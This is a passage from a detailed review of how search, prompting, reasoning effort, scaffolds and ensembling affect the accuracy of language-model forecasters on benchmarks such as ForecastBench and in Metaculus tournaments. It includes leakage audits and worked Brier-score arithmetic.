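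The other parts of the system brought gains of a similar size. A single forecast with search scored 0.1182, and the average of ten scored 0.1140. A supervisor that was given only the ten forecasts and produced its own scored 0.1168, worse than the average, while the supervisor with search scored 0.1125. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra searches, because only the second supervisor used the average when its confidence was low. Applying only the final correction to the average of ten improved its score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

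The complete system also scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters, which is widely quoted as 0.108 against 0.111. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so the system may have been slightly better or slightly worse than the superforecasters. It would have scored worse than them without the final correction, which raises the same fairness problem as the 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting. But Alur and colleagues also applied the correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, and the system still scored better, even against the correction strength that gave the superforecasters their best score.

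On its own, o3 scored 0.1221 on these questions, so the elicitation gap was about 0.0145. The gap was less than half as large on a harder set that Alur and colleagues built from 322 heavily traded prediction markets, with five forecast dates each. On that set, o3 alone scored 0.1324, the complete system 0.1258 and the market price 0.1106. The supervisor didn't obviously help here either, since the system scored 0.1242 without it.

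### The leakage audit

Both comparisons are backtests. Alur and colleagues blocked some web pages that often revealed later information, and had a language model check 4,411 search responses for leaks, of which it flagged 236. They also checked 502 responses by hand. The model had flagged 81 of these, but only 16 of the 81 contained leaks. It had missed 9 leaks among the other 421. From these counts, they estimate that 1.65% of all responses leaked.

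This is probably too low. Flagged responses made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of the full set, so the sample overstates the share of leaks that the checking model catches. If the model missed leaks in unflagged responses at the same rate across the full set as in the sample (9 in 421), the total would be about 3%.

The leaks seem to have had little effect on the score. Removing everything the checking model flagged changed the score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags gave 0.1166. Neither check accounts for leaks the checking model missed, but both changes are small compared with the 0.009 gain from search.

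When Alur and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b into the same pipeline, it scored 0.1076 on the harder set, better than the market. Their audit found that 17% of its news queries had returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the questions, so they dismissed the result. A developer who had audited the pipeline with o3 and then switched models would have missed this leak.

### Why removing search hurt so much in the live test

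On seven nights in August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on 250 open markets a night, with and without search. They withheld the market prices and blocked the main prediction-market websites. By August 26, 64 of the markets had closed. On these, the system's Brier score was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. The claim that removing search makes the Brier score 3.6 times as high comes from this result. The market price scored 0.1111, but 64 markets are too few to show whether the system is more accurate than the market.

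In the backtest, removing search raised the score by only 8%. What explains the difference?

The ratio is so large partly because o3 scored very badly without search. Its score was well above the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get, so it must have been confidently wrong about many of these markets. The ratio therefore reflects o3's overconfidence without search as much as its accuracy with it. With search, o3's score was 2.5 times better than that of a constant 50% forecast.

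The markets that closed so quickly may also be unusual. A market on whether something will happen by December can close in August if it happens early, and a model without news will probably rate such an event as unlikely. Alur and colleagues scored forecasts on the markets that were still open against the current market price instead of the outcome. The average squared distance from the price was 0.0910 without search, only 1.7 times the 0.0522 with search.

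The most general explanation is the age of the model's knowledge. Alur and colleagues give o3's knowledge cutoff as May 31, 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. If the May 2024 date is right, o3's knowledge was less than two months out of date for the ForecastBench questions and more than 14 months out of date for the live markets.

### How accuracy falls as knowledge ages

Dai and colleagues built a benchmark, Daily Oracle, that shows this effect over a longer period. They used a language model to write questions from daily news articles, then tested eight models on 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from January 2020 to December 2024. Without retrieval, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on the true-or-false questions, barely better than guessing, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on the multiple-choice questions. People often quote these declines as 21.55%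 and 11.33%, which are relative to the starting accuracy. In percentage points, they are 14 and 6.6.

Much of this decline occurred because many of the early questions concerned events in the models' training data, so the models could answer them from memory. The change in accuracy around each model's training cutoff is more informative, but it is uneven. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 4% per year before its cutoff and 19% per year after it, but its accuracy on true-or-false questions fell more slowly after the cutoff than before. Some models also increasingly refused to answer, and refusals counted as errors.

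To test how much accuracy retrieval could restore, Dai and colleagues gave the models news archives that ended on different dates. An archive that continued past the model's training cutoff generally helped, but accuracy dropped again soon after the archive ended. They plot these results but don't give an average for how much of the lost accuracy retrieval recovered. Some of Mixtral's improvement came from answering more questions, because it refused 14–28% of them without articles and 3–15% with them.

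Dai and colleagues found that accuracy still fell over time when the models could search for articles published up to the day before the answer came out. It fell for most models even when the researchers gave them the article containing the answer, although accuracy in that test was around 90%. The researchers suggest that an outdated model also gets worse at interpreting new text, in which case search can't fully replace more recent training.

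### Why early retrieval added little

In the original ForecastBench test, the superforecasters scored 0.096. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, scored 0.122 without news and 0.127 with it, so it remained far behind the humans either way. On the larger set of 1,000 questions that only models answered, news made all of the leading models that Karger and colleagues tested both ways worse:

| Model | Without news | With news |
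|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4o | 0.128 | 0.137 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.134 | 0.139 |

GPT-4o did improve slightly with news on the smaller set that the humans answered, from 0.137 to 0.133.

The superforecasters' score of 0.096 and their score of 0.111 in the AIA comparison come from the same forecasts, averaged differently. Karger and colleagues weighted market and dataset questions equally, while Alur and colleagues averaged over all 498 forecasts, 422 of which were on dataset questions. By Alur and colleagues' method, the best 2024 model scored 0.133.

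News might not have helped for several reasons. Karger and colleagues used one-shot retrieval, and Alur and colleagues got almost no gain from their weakest one-shot search (0.0013), even with a newer model. The models were also fairly up to date, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cutoff in April 2024, three months before the questions. Many of the questions were about data series, such as a chess player's rating, for which the prompt already contained a recent value. A news article is unlikely to add much to that.

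Alur and colleagues emphasise another explanation, that the prompts also contained market prices, which already reflect the news. They tested it on the 76 market questions:

| | No search | Agentic search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No market price | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| Market price in the prompt | 0.103 | 0.075 | 0.028 |

The price alone closed about 42% of the gap between no search and agentic search, but search helped almost as much when the model had the price as when it didn't. The experiment used a strong search, so a price might still make a weak one redundant.

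### Choosing a search provider

Unlike the backtest, Metaculus' live tests give developers little reason to look for the best search service. In early 2025, Wilson and Bash of Metaculus ran the same bot with AskNews, a news search service, and with two competitors, Perplexity and Exa. The bot did best with AskNews, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Does Your Bot's Search Provider Matter?* (2026), Metaculus' follow-up covering the first two quarters and the autumn of 2025, found that the leading provider changed from season to season.

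Metaculus repeated the comparison in its spring 2026 tournament, with eleven bots that all used the model DeepSeek-R1 but had different research set-ups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 peer-score points per question, with a 95% interval from −2.04 to 8.99. AskNews averaged 3.23, with an interval from −0.29 to 6.76. AskNews scored higher than eight other set-ups, but its interval overlapped with those of five of them, including a bot that did no research. The three whose intervals did not overlap with it were two versions of Exa and Google's search tool for Gemini.

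These tests can't rule out differences that would matter to a developer. If the errors of the Sonar Pro and AskNews bots were independent, their scores would have to differ by about 6.5 points per question for the difference to be significant. A true advantage of two or three points could easily go undetected for several seasons. In the AIA backtest, service A's measured advantage may be partly due to leakage, since both of the leaks that Alur and colleagues describe in detail came from A.

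It is harder to explain why the bot without research wasn't clearly worse, since o3 did so badly without search in August 2025 and DeepSeek-R1 was more than a year old by the end of the tournament. One likely reason is that Metaculus' prompt includes background on the question, detailed resolution criteria and today's date, so even this bot had some recent information. DeepSeek-R1 may also be worse than newer models at using what it finds.

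A survey of bot makers after the tournament, *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* (spring 2026), was also inconclusive. It found no statistically significant link between a bot's score and its search provider, and only a weak link between score and the number of sources.

### How retrieval goes wrong

Retrieving old news can make forecasts less accurate. In Dai and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with retrieval than without it when the archive ended before the model's training cutoff. The articles were then less current than what the model had already learned, and they probably influenced its forecasts too much because they were in the prompt.

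Irrelevant text can also change a forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model on Daily Oracle without retrieval, but it became less accurate when given five retrieved articles. Dai and colleagues think irrelevant or confusing articles interfered with what the model already knew. Their program always included the five best matches, however poor they were. Filtering articles for relevance helps, as does letting the model decide whether to search. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) proposes separately testing when an agent should search, reason from what it has, or rely on an outside forecast.

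Treating an open question as settled is a more damaging error. Suppose a question asks whether the Senate will pass a bill by June, and the search finds that a Senate committee has approved it. If the summary says only that "the Senate approved the bill", the model may answer 99%. To guard against this, Metaculus' prompt gives today's date and states that the resolution criteria "have not yet been satisfied". That is a useful hint in a live tournament, but it doesn't correct the summary.

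Bots sometimes can't read the page that matters most to a forecast. One spring 2026 question asked for the average US price of gasoline in April, and Metaculus resolved it with a figure from a government website. A bot that can't extract the table from such a site has to rely on news articles, which may mention an older figure or none. The developer of GreeneiBot2, which won the tournament, says that it takes screenshots of the pages linked in a question and has GPT-5 read them, or sends a program to operate a web browser. Metaculus warns that this may not be why the bot won, but the spring 2026 survey also recommends adding good web scraping and working more on research than on reasoning.

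One bot developer argues in *Better AI Fact Finding Through Model Choice* that AI forecasters generally reason well enough and that their main weakness is making up facts. On this view, a retrieved page is useful only if the model reports it accurately.

### Does the gain belong to the model or to its information?

When Dai and colleagues gave models the article that contained the answer, the high scores measured reading comprehension rather than forecasting. Giving a model the market price is a less extreme case of supplying the answer. In the AIA tests, o3 without search scored 0.103 when given the price, which is worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by copying the price.

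On the harder set of markets, the system with search was less accurate than the market price but seemed to have information, or a way of using it, that the price didn't fully reflect. Alur and colleagues looked for the mixture of market price and system forecast that best fitted the outcomes. The system had a weight of 0.33 in the best mixture (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47), which scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the price alone.

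One way to separate the two contributions is to keep the search tools the same and change the model. In the AIA pipeline without the supervisor, GPT-4o scored 0.1485 on the harder set, GPT-5 0.1412 and o3 0.1242. All three models had the same search service, so access to a better one can't explain these large differences. But each model wrote its own queries, so a better score could reflect better searching or better use of the results. Prophet Arena, another forecasting benchmark, limits models to fixed news sources, which makes it easier to compare how well they use the same information. Alur and colleagues object that this removes arguably the most important part of the job.

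At least some of the gain from agentic search should count as the model's ability, because the model must understand what information is missing to choose the next query well. The news archive and the search service are not part of that ability, and a weaker model could use them too.

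## Prompts, reasoning effort and multi-step scaffolds

Once a model has been given news, a developer can still change how it works on the question by rewording the prompt, letting the model reason for longer before it answers, or running it inside a program that leads it through several steps. People often call all three scaffolding, although strictly only the program is a scaffold. The three methods differ a lot in cost. Rewording the prompt is the cheapest, and researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than the other two.

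### The wording of the prompt

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions with four models that had no access to search (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B). The control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%. The other 37 each added or changed one thing, and the researchers compared each prompt's Brier score with the control's on the same question and model.

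| Prompt | Idea | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based reasoning | Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would this happen? | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | Start from how often such events have happened, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Chain of thought | Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Superforecasting persona | Answer as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Tipping | Offer the model a tip | +0.006 |
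| Bayesian reasoning | Update a starting probability on the evidence | +0.030 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | Propose several answers, evaluate them and pick one | +0.033 |

Only the two harmful effects at the bottom were statistically significant. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, so the best prompt improved them by only about 6%.

Good wording may still help. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.0055, so the study would miss a true improvement of 0.01 more often than not. An improvement of that size would be useful, since the best search in Alur and colleagues' backtest added only 0.009. The published p-values also look too high. Judging by the test statistics beside them, the "unadjusted" values already include a correction for testing many prompts, and the "adjusted" values apply it again. With a single correction, the p-value for the frequency prompt falls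 from 0.77 to 0.13, but the result is still not significant.

A second study, by Schoenegger and colleagues, gives a better reason for doubt. They combined the more promising prompts, added several from other researchers and from automatic prompt generators, and included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. They reused the same 100 questions, which should have favoured any prompt that had done well on them by luck. Even so, combining "base rate first" with "chain of thought" changed the score by 0.000. The best of the 18 new prompts improved it by 0.009, which was not significant.

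One of the 18 prompts, written by superforecasters, made forecasts significantly worse, by 0.023. It asks the model to state the odds of the event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each is true, and then settle on final odds. A procedure that suits a skilled person may just give a model more chances to make mistakes.

The prompts that reduced accuracy in the first study also pushed forecasts further from 50%. The average distance was 20 percentage points with the Bayesian prompt, compared with 13 for the control. But this can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because the average distance was about 17 points with both "chain of thought" and "propose-evaluate-select", and only the second reduced accuracy.

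Asking for a forecast in the form of a story also lowers accuracy, even when the model has the same news articles, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025). People sometimes use fiction to get a model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse, and the forecasts they get this way may be less accurate.

Better wording could do little to improve forecasts on many of the questions in the 38-prompt study. For example, no prompt can make up for the lack of a weather forecast when the question is whether the average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand's airport will be higher in a week's time.

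### Searching for a better prompt automatically

Researchers can also have a program write the prompts and keep the ones that score best. *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (2025) describes one such optimiser, built by Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus. Gemini 2.5 Pro started from Metaculus' standard prompt and wrote 25 alternatives using web research. The optimiser tried each on 112 open Metaculus questions, with news from AskNews. Gemini then altered and combined the five best to make another 25, and the cycle continued until the optimiser had tried 100. Wilson then tested the top few on 230 other questions, which avoids most of the bias from picking the best of many attempts.

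None of these questions had resolved, so Wilson scored the forecasts against the community prediction, the combined forecast of Metaculus' human users. If *c* is the community's probability and *p* is the bot's, the score is

100 × [*c*(log₂ *p* + 1) + (1 − *c*)(log₂(1 − *p*) + 1)].

This is the bot's expected baseline score if the community forecast is exactly right. It is available immediately and doesn't depend on luck in individual outcomes, but a bot can't gain by being more accurate than the community. If the community forecast is 20%, a bot that also forecasts 20% gets 27.8 points and one that forecasts 5% gets 7.6, even if 5% is the better forecast.

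Copying the community on every test question would have scored 38.8, and saying 50% every time would have scored 0. The results, with 90% intervals, were:

| Model | Standard prompt | Better of the two optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.35 ± 7.96 | 11.72 ± 4.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 ± 6.28 | 21.53 ± 4.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 ± 3.9 | 18.11 ± 3.52 |

The smallest model gained most, and DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the three, gained nothing. The prompts that worked for GPT-4.1 are long and rely heavily on arguing both sides. They also helped two other OpenAI models but made Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 worse. A developer who switches models may therefore have to search for prompts again.

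The optimised GPT-4.1 prompt then did worse than the standard prompt in the autumn 2025 tournament. It averaged +2.76 peer-score points per question, while the same model with the standard prompt averaged +4.71, over about 350 questions each. Metaculus lists several untested explanations, including that the community predictions may have been out of date or that the questions may have been unlike those in the tournament. Wilson also ran each prompt once per question, whereas the live bots combine five forecasts. If the new prompt mainly prevented occasional wild answers, combining five forecasts would already have removed much of their effect.

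The reversal may also be mostly noise. In spring 2026, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt averaged 6.84 against Metaculus' other in-house bots, with a 95% interval from 3.10 to 10.57. With an interval that wide, a two-point difference is weak evidence. The bot came 7th of 65, just ahead of a plain GPT-5.2 bot. No GPT-4.1 bot with the standard prompt was in the published top twelve, so any that took part scored below 5.89. Taken together, the tests don't show that the optimised prompt improves or harms live forecasts.

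Metaculus concludes that prompting alone can't raise a weaker model to the level of the best ones. That seems right given the size of the gains so far, although a good prompt might still be worth using with a small, cheap model.

### More reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and developers can usually set how much they write. This differs from telling an ordinary model to think step by step, because the company that made the reasoning model has trained it to use the extra text well.

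The cleanest evidence on reasoning effort comes from two pairs of Metaculus bots in spring 2026. The bots in each pair used the same model and prompt, and both got news from AskNews, but only one had the high reasoning setting. The scores are average peer-score points per question against the other in-house bots, with 95% intervals.

| Model | High reasoning | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
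| GPT-5.2 | 8.62 (5.12 to 12.11) | 6.47 (3.68 to 9.26) | 2.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.94 (6.35 to 11.53) | 6.20 (2.88 to 9.52) | 2.74 |

The intervals overlap in both pairs. If the two bots' errors were independent, a difference would need to exceed about 4 points to be significant. Shared errors would lower that threshold, but a proper test would compare the bots question by question. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning scored 11.32, 2.7 points more than its successor at the same setting. More reasoning probably helps a little, but these results are also compatible with no effect.

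Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that the organisation's simple template bot won the tournament in early 2025 when it ran on o1, while its GPT-4o bot came 44th, second to last. But the two models differ in more than reasoning, and both bots had news. In the prompt study by Schoenegger and colleagues, where neither model had news, o1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o, scoring 0.216 against 0.208 (lower is better). The researchers capped o1's output at 4,000 tokens, which may have cut some of its reasoning short. Both models had the same knowledge cutoff, more than a year before the questions resolved. Longer reasoning may add little accuracy when a model has no recent information.

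GPT-4o did much better inside a more elaborate program. In the tournament where the simple GPT-4o bot came 44th, a hobbyist's scaffolded bot using GPT-4o and its smaller version came 8th.

### A program that keeps a written belief

Most forecasting scaffolds are built around agentic search. After several rounds, the search history can run to many pages, and models tend to use long texts poorly. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested whether it helps to have the model keep a short written summary of its beliefs and revise it at every step.

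The system, called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, works like this:

1. The program gives the model the question, the date, the market price if there is one, and the history so far.
2. The model returns a belief state and an action in a single answer. The belief state contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The model must also explain why its probability changed.
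3. The program carries out the action. This may be a web search, opening a page, or fetching data such as past share prices. In backtests, a second model removes search results that contain later information.
4. The program adds the belief state, the action and the result to the history and returns to the first step.
5. The loop ends when the model submits a forecast or reaches ten steps.

In symbols, the history *m* grows as

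*m*ₜ = *m*ₜ₋₁ ⊕ (*b*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ),

where *b* is the belief state, *a* the action, *o* what came back, and ⊕ means appending. The system runs the whole loop five times and averages the results.

One of Murphy's examples is the question of whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. In one run, the model started at 50%. It dropped to 5% after a first search because attempts to rename places usually fail, then rose to 65% after finding the executive order and that Google Maps had changed its label. Several more searches were inconclusive. At the last step, the model combined two earlier concerns, that the web address looked like an old static page's and that WorldAtlas relies on fixed map images that somebody has to edit by hand, and submitted 28%. The site did not change in time.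 The other four runs missed the point about the maps, and the average forecast was 57%.

### Testing the belief state

To test whether the summary matters, Murphy ran the same loop with the same tools on 400 ForecastBench questions, but without asking for a belief state. The scores below are on the Brier Index (higher is better).

| Model | Overall, no belief state | Overall change with it (95% interval) | Change on market questions |
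|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 (1.95 to 4.25) | +5.34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 (1.12 to 3.02) | +4.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 (−0.86 to 0.002) | −0.62 |

The belief state clearly improved both Gemini models' forecasts and may have slightly worsened GPT-5.4's. Almost all of the benefit was on market questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's market index rose from 78.9 to 84.2, which means its Brier score fell from about 0.045 to 0.025.

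But the prompt contained the market price, and copying that price would have scored 81.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than that without the belief state, so about half of its improvement only brought it level with the price. The rest may be luck, since Murphy's final version of the system, which combines the five runs differently, beat the price by a statistically insignificant 2.3 points. It was level with the price on the first 100 market questions and 5.1 points ahead on the second 100.

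Murphy doesn't know why the belief state helped only the Gemini models. One clue is that it made their runs more consistent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation between runs on the same market question fell from 0.094 to 0.030, while for GPT-5.4 it rose slightly. Writing down a probability at each step may stop the model from drifting from the market price without good reason. It may also lead to better search queries, but Murphy could not test this.

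The complete system scored 73.3, compared with 69.9 for a baseline that uses no language model. The baseline gives the market price on market questions and the historical frequency for that type of question on dataset questions. The system's advantage over the baseline was significant and came mostly from dataset questions, where the system could fetch the data. Cassi, a leading ForecastBench entrant, scored 70.8.

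The comparison with Cassi somewhat favors Murphy's system. Cassi submitted its forecasts in autumn 2025, before anyone knew the answers, while Murphy ran a backtest with a model released in 2026. The model's stated cutoff is January 2025, and an audit flagged leaks in only 1.5% of the system's search results, but neither fact rules out leakage. The belief-state comparison is more trustworthy because both versions used the same model and tools.

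If the summary is good enough, the program might not need the rest of the history. Murphy tested this on 100 new questions by keeping only the latest belief state, action and result. This version scored 75.1 and the full-history version scored 72.7, but the interval for the difference just included zero (−0.17 to 4.36). The comparison left out eight questions on which some runs failed to finish. The result suggests that a program can discard old search results without forecasting much worse, which would make long runs cheaper.

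### Why doing the sums properly did not help

Despite the system's name, the model does not apply Bayes' rule. It reads the evidence and writes down a new number. Murphy also built a version that does the arithmetic explicitly. For each batch of evidence, a model rates from 0 to 10 how typical it would be if the answer were Yes, *r*(1), and if it were No, *r*(0). The program computes a weight

λ = ln[(*r*(1) + 0.5) / (*r*(0) + 0.5)],

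multiplies it by a factor α, and adds it to the log-odds of the current forecast. Suppose the forecast is 50% and the ratings are 8 and 4. Then λ is 0.64, and with α = 1 the forecast rises to 65%. With α = 0.35, it rises only to 56%. The factor is there because pieces of evidence overlap: five articles based on the same press release should not count as five independent reports.

On 80 questions, the starting forecasts scored 63.1 before any evidence. With the same evidence, the best explicit version scored 65.7 and the model's own updating scored 70.4. Murphy chose α using the test questions, which gave the explicit version an unfair advantage.

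The ratings are probably the weak point. Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if the likelihoods are right, and a model's rating of how "typical" a set of search results looks is a crude substitute for a likelihood. The Bayesian prompt that lowered accuracy in the 38-prompt study may have had a similar problem. Metaculus found that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did badly in both rounds of its prompt optimisation, though the sample was small.

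### Two successful systems whose parts nobody has separated

Ablations like Murphy's are rare for the bots that do well in tournaments. Cassi came 6th in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, with an average of 14.2 peer-score points per question. Murphy describes it as using search, tools and, on ForecastBench's market questions, the crowd's forecast. Its entry on the ForecastBench leaderboard is named "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests it combines several forecasts and then adjusts them using the crowd's. We can't tell from its tournament result how much each of these contributes to its accuracy.

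The maker of GreeneiBot2, which won the same tournament, has given a more detailed description, which Metaculus summarises. For each question, the bot reads the linked pages and runs several kinds of research in parallel, getting news and a longer report from AskNews, querying two Perplexity models, and searching the web with GPT-5. It then uses models to make several forecasts, combines them, and checks that the result follows the platform's rules. For numerical questions, it builds a full probability curve, with spikes at especially likely values.

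The bot's description doesn't show which parts matter. The bot might do as well with half of its research sources, or most of its lead might come from how it handles numerical questions. Someone copying the design would have to copy all of it or run their own ablations.

### What a program can supply that a prompt can't

A prompt can tell a model to start from the base rate, but the model then has to remember or guess that rate, while a program can look it up. For the Clermont-Ferrand question, the program could download decades of temperature records, find the years when early December was about as warm as it is now, and count how often the following week was warmer.

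Code is also better than intuition for many questions about time series. Suppose a share costs $100 and the question is whether it will be above $105 in a month. If its price typically moves 1.5% a day, the standard deviation over 21 trading days is about 6.9%, and a simple model with no trend gives a 24% chance. A language model without tools may give a similar estimate, but it can't look up how much the share has moved lately.

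Asking a model to break an event into parts did not help in the 38-prompt study (+0.007, not significant). A program can go further by researching each part separately and passing the findings on. It can also check the draft forecast against the resolution criteria in a separate step. This could help with questions like the WorldAtlas one, where most of the evidence was about whether the US government and Google had adopted the new name, but the question was about one website's maps.

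Newer models do some of this without a scaffold. Reasoning models usually split up a question and consider both sides before they answer, which may be why DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing from prompts full of such instructions. GPT-5.4 seems to keep track of its evidence well enough without a written summary. A good model chooses its own queries when it has a search tool, and it can write the share-price calculation itself when it has a code tool. Metaculus now suggests that bot makers try the web search built into models. The developer still has to provide the tools and the data, and a model in a single run can't compare its answer with those of four independent runs.

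A program can also supply a forecast when the model fails to finish one. In Murphy's early tests on market questions, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 submitted a forecast in 6.2% of its runs without the belief state and 82.4% with it. When a run failed, the program could fall back on the last probability the model had written in its belief state, but without a belief state it counted the forecast as 50%. Murphy left out the resulting large gains because they mixed better forecasting with recovery from failure. The same effect could have inflated the Gemini results if some of those runs failed too. Still, the recovery is very helpful to someone who just wants usable forecasts from Kimi.

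## Combining forecasts and correcting their calibration

Murphy's system runs its whole search loop five times and averages the results. Metaculus' simple bot also combines five forecasts. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, but their average usually scores better than a typical single run. Some developers then apply a statistical correction to the result. Neither the averaging nor the correction adds information about the question.

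### Why averaging helps

Suppose three runs of a bot assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.1167. The mean forecast is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.0267 equals the variance of the three forecasts, which is their average squared distance from their mean.

The same holds for any set of forecasts. Write *f̄* for the mean forecast, and split each forecast's error into its distance from the mean and the mean's own error:

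*f*ᵢ − *o* = (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) + (*f̄* − *o*).

Now square both sides and average over the forecasts. The cross term vanishes because the distances from the mean sum to zero, which leaves

(*f̄* − *o*)² = average of (*f*ᵢ − *o*)² − variance among the forecasts.

The mean forecast therefore never has a worse Brier score than its members have on average. If the event in the example had not happened, the members' scores would have averaged 0.5167 and the mean forecast would have scored 0.49, which is again 0.0267 better. But the mean forecast can easily do worse than its best member. The run that forecast 0.9 scored 0.01, and averaging is attractive only because nobody knew beforehand which run would score best.

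Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, warns against taking the formula as a reason to look for forecasts that disagree, because its terms can't vary independently. In the example, a fourth forecast of 0.1 would add disagreement by being badly wrong. It would more than triple the variance, to 0.0875, but it would also lower the mean to 0.55 and more than double the mean's squared error, to 0.2025.

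### Why repeated runs soon stop helping

Over many questions, the gain depends on how far the forecasts go wrong together. Suppose each forecast's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasts have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of *n* errors is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

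Averaging more forecasts shrinks only the second term. The table shows the share of a single forecast's error variance that remains after averaging.

| Forecasts averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 84% | 97% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 82% | 96% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 80% | 96% |

Combining two forecasts gives half of the achievable reduction, five give 80% and ten give 90%, regardless of how correlated the forecasts are. Increasing the number of runs from five to fifty therefore adds little.

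Repeated runs of one model have highly correlated errors because they share the model's training and usually the prompt and much of the news. Alur and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.1182 for a single forecast from their search agent and 0.1140 for the average of ten. Applying the formula to these scores counts any bias common to all the runs as shared error and gives an estimated correlation of ρ ≈ 0.96. At that correlation, averaging an unlimited number of runs would have lowered the score only to about 0.1135.

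Asking one model to play several characters probably doesn't improve its forecasts much. Metaculus tried it in one informal bot and in an experiment on 30 questions, and found little or no improvement.

### Different models

Models from different companies should have less error in common than runs of the same model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs when it compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging one forecast from each of two equally accurate models removes 10% of the error. Averaging ten runs of a single model removes less than 4% if their correlation is 0.96. The two correlations come from different questions and set-ups, so this comparison is only an illustration, but it explains why developers add a second model before a tenth run.

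Adding a second model can help even if it is somewhat worse than the first. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, a plain average of their forecasts beats the better one if the weaker one's Brier score is at most about 23% higher. For example, if the better model scores 0.100, a partner that scores 0.120 helps slightly and one that scores 0.130 does harm. With a correlation of 0.96, the limit is about 4%. Metaculus reports that the highest-placing open-source bot of spring 2026 includes xAI's model Grok specifically because Grok's errors have a low correlation with those of the other models. The forecasting company Mantic chose the members of an experimental four-model ensemble in the same way.

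*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that the correlation of 0.8 between the models' errors comes from overlapping training data, similar feedback from human raters and similar architectures. But the correlation is little evidence that the models make the same mistakes, because the study defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Even two models with no information about the questions would have errors with a correlation of 0.86 if each answered 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the questions resolved Yes. The outcome would contribute a variance of 0.25 to both errors, while the noise would contribute only 0.04 to each. The measured correlation is still the right number for the averaging formula, since averaging can't remove the unpredictability of events. The study acknowledges that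 some of the outcomes may also have leaked into the models' training data.

Questions with several possible wrong answers give better evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. A Google model and a model from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated any direct relationship between them. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. These were not forecasting questions, but if the pattern carries over, combining the leading models will improve accuracy less and less as those models get better.

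### The silicon crowd

In the best-known test of such an ensemble, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) put 31 yes-or-no questions from a live Metaculus tournament to twelve models in the winter of 2023–24. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The researchers put each question to each model three times within 48 hours of its opening and took the median of all the answers. The human benchmark was the median forecast of the tournament's participants, who numbered 925 in total.

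The model crowd scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.85). The model crowd did significantly better than always forecasting 50% (p = 0.026). In the abstract, Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that models can rival the accuracy of human crowds.

That is a generous reading of results from 31 questions. The study's equivalence test could only rule out differences of more than 0.081 Brier points. By comparison, superforecasters led the best model by 0.026 in the first ForecastBench round, which was widely regarded as a clear human win. The study also compared the two sets of scores as if they came from unrelated questions, which usually reduces statistical power. The human forecasts were early ones, and for 15 of the questions the participants could not yet see what the rest of the crowd thought.

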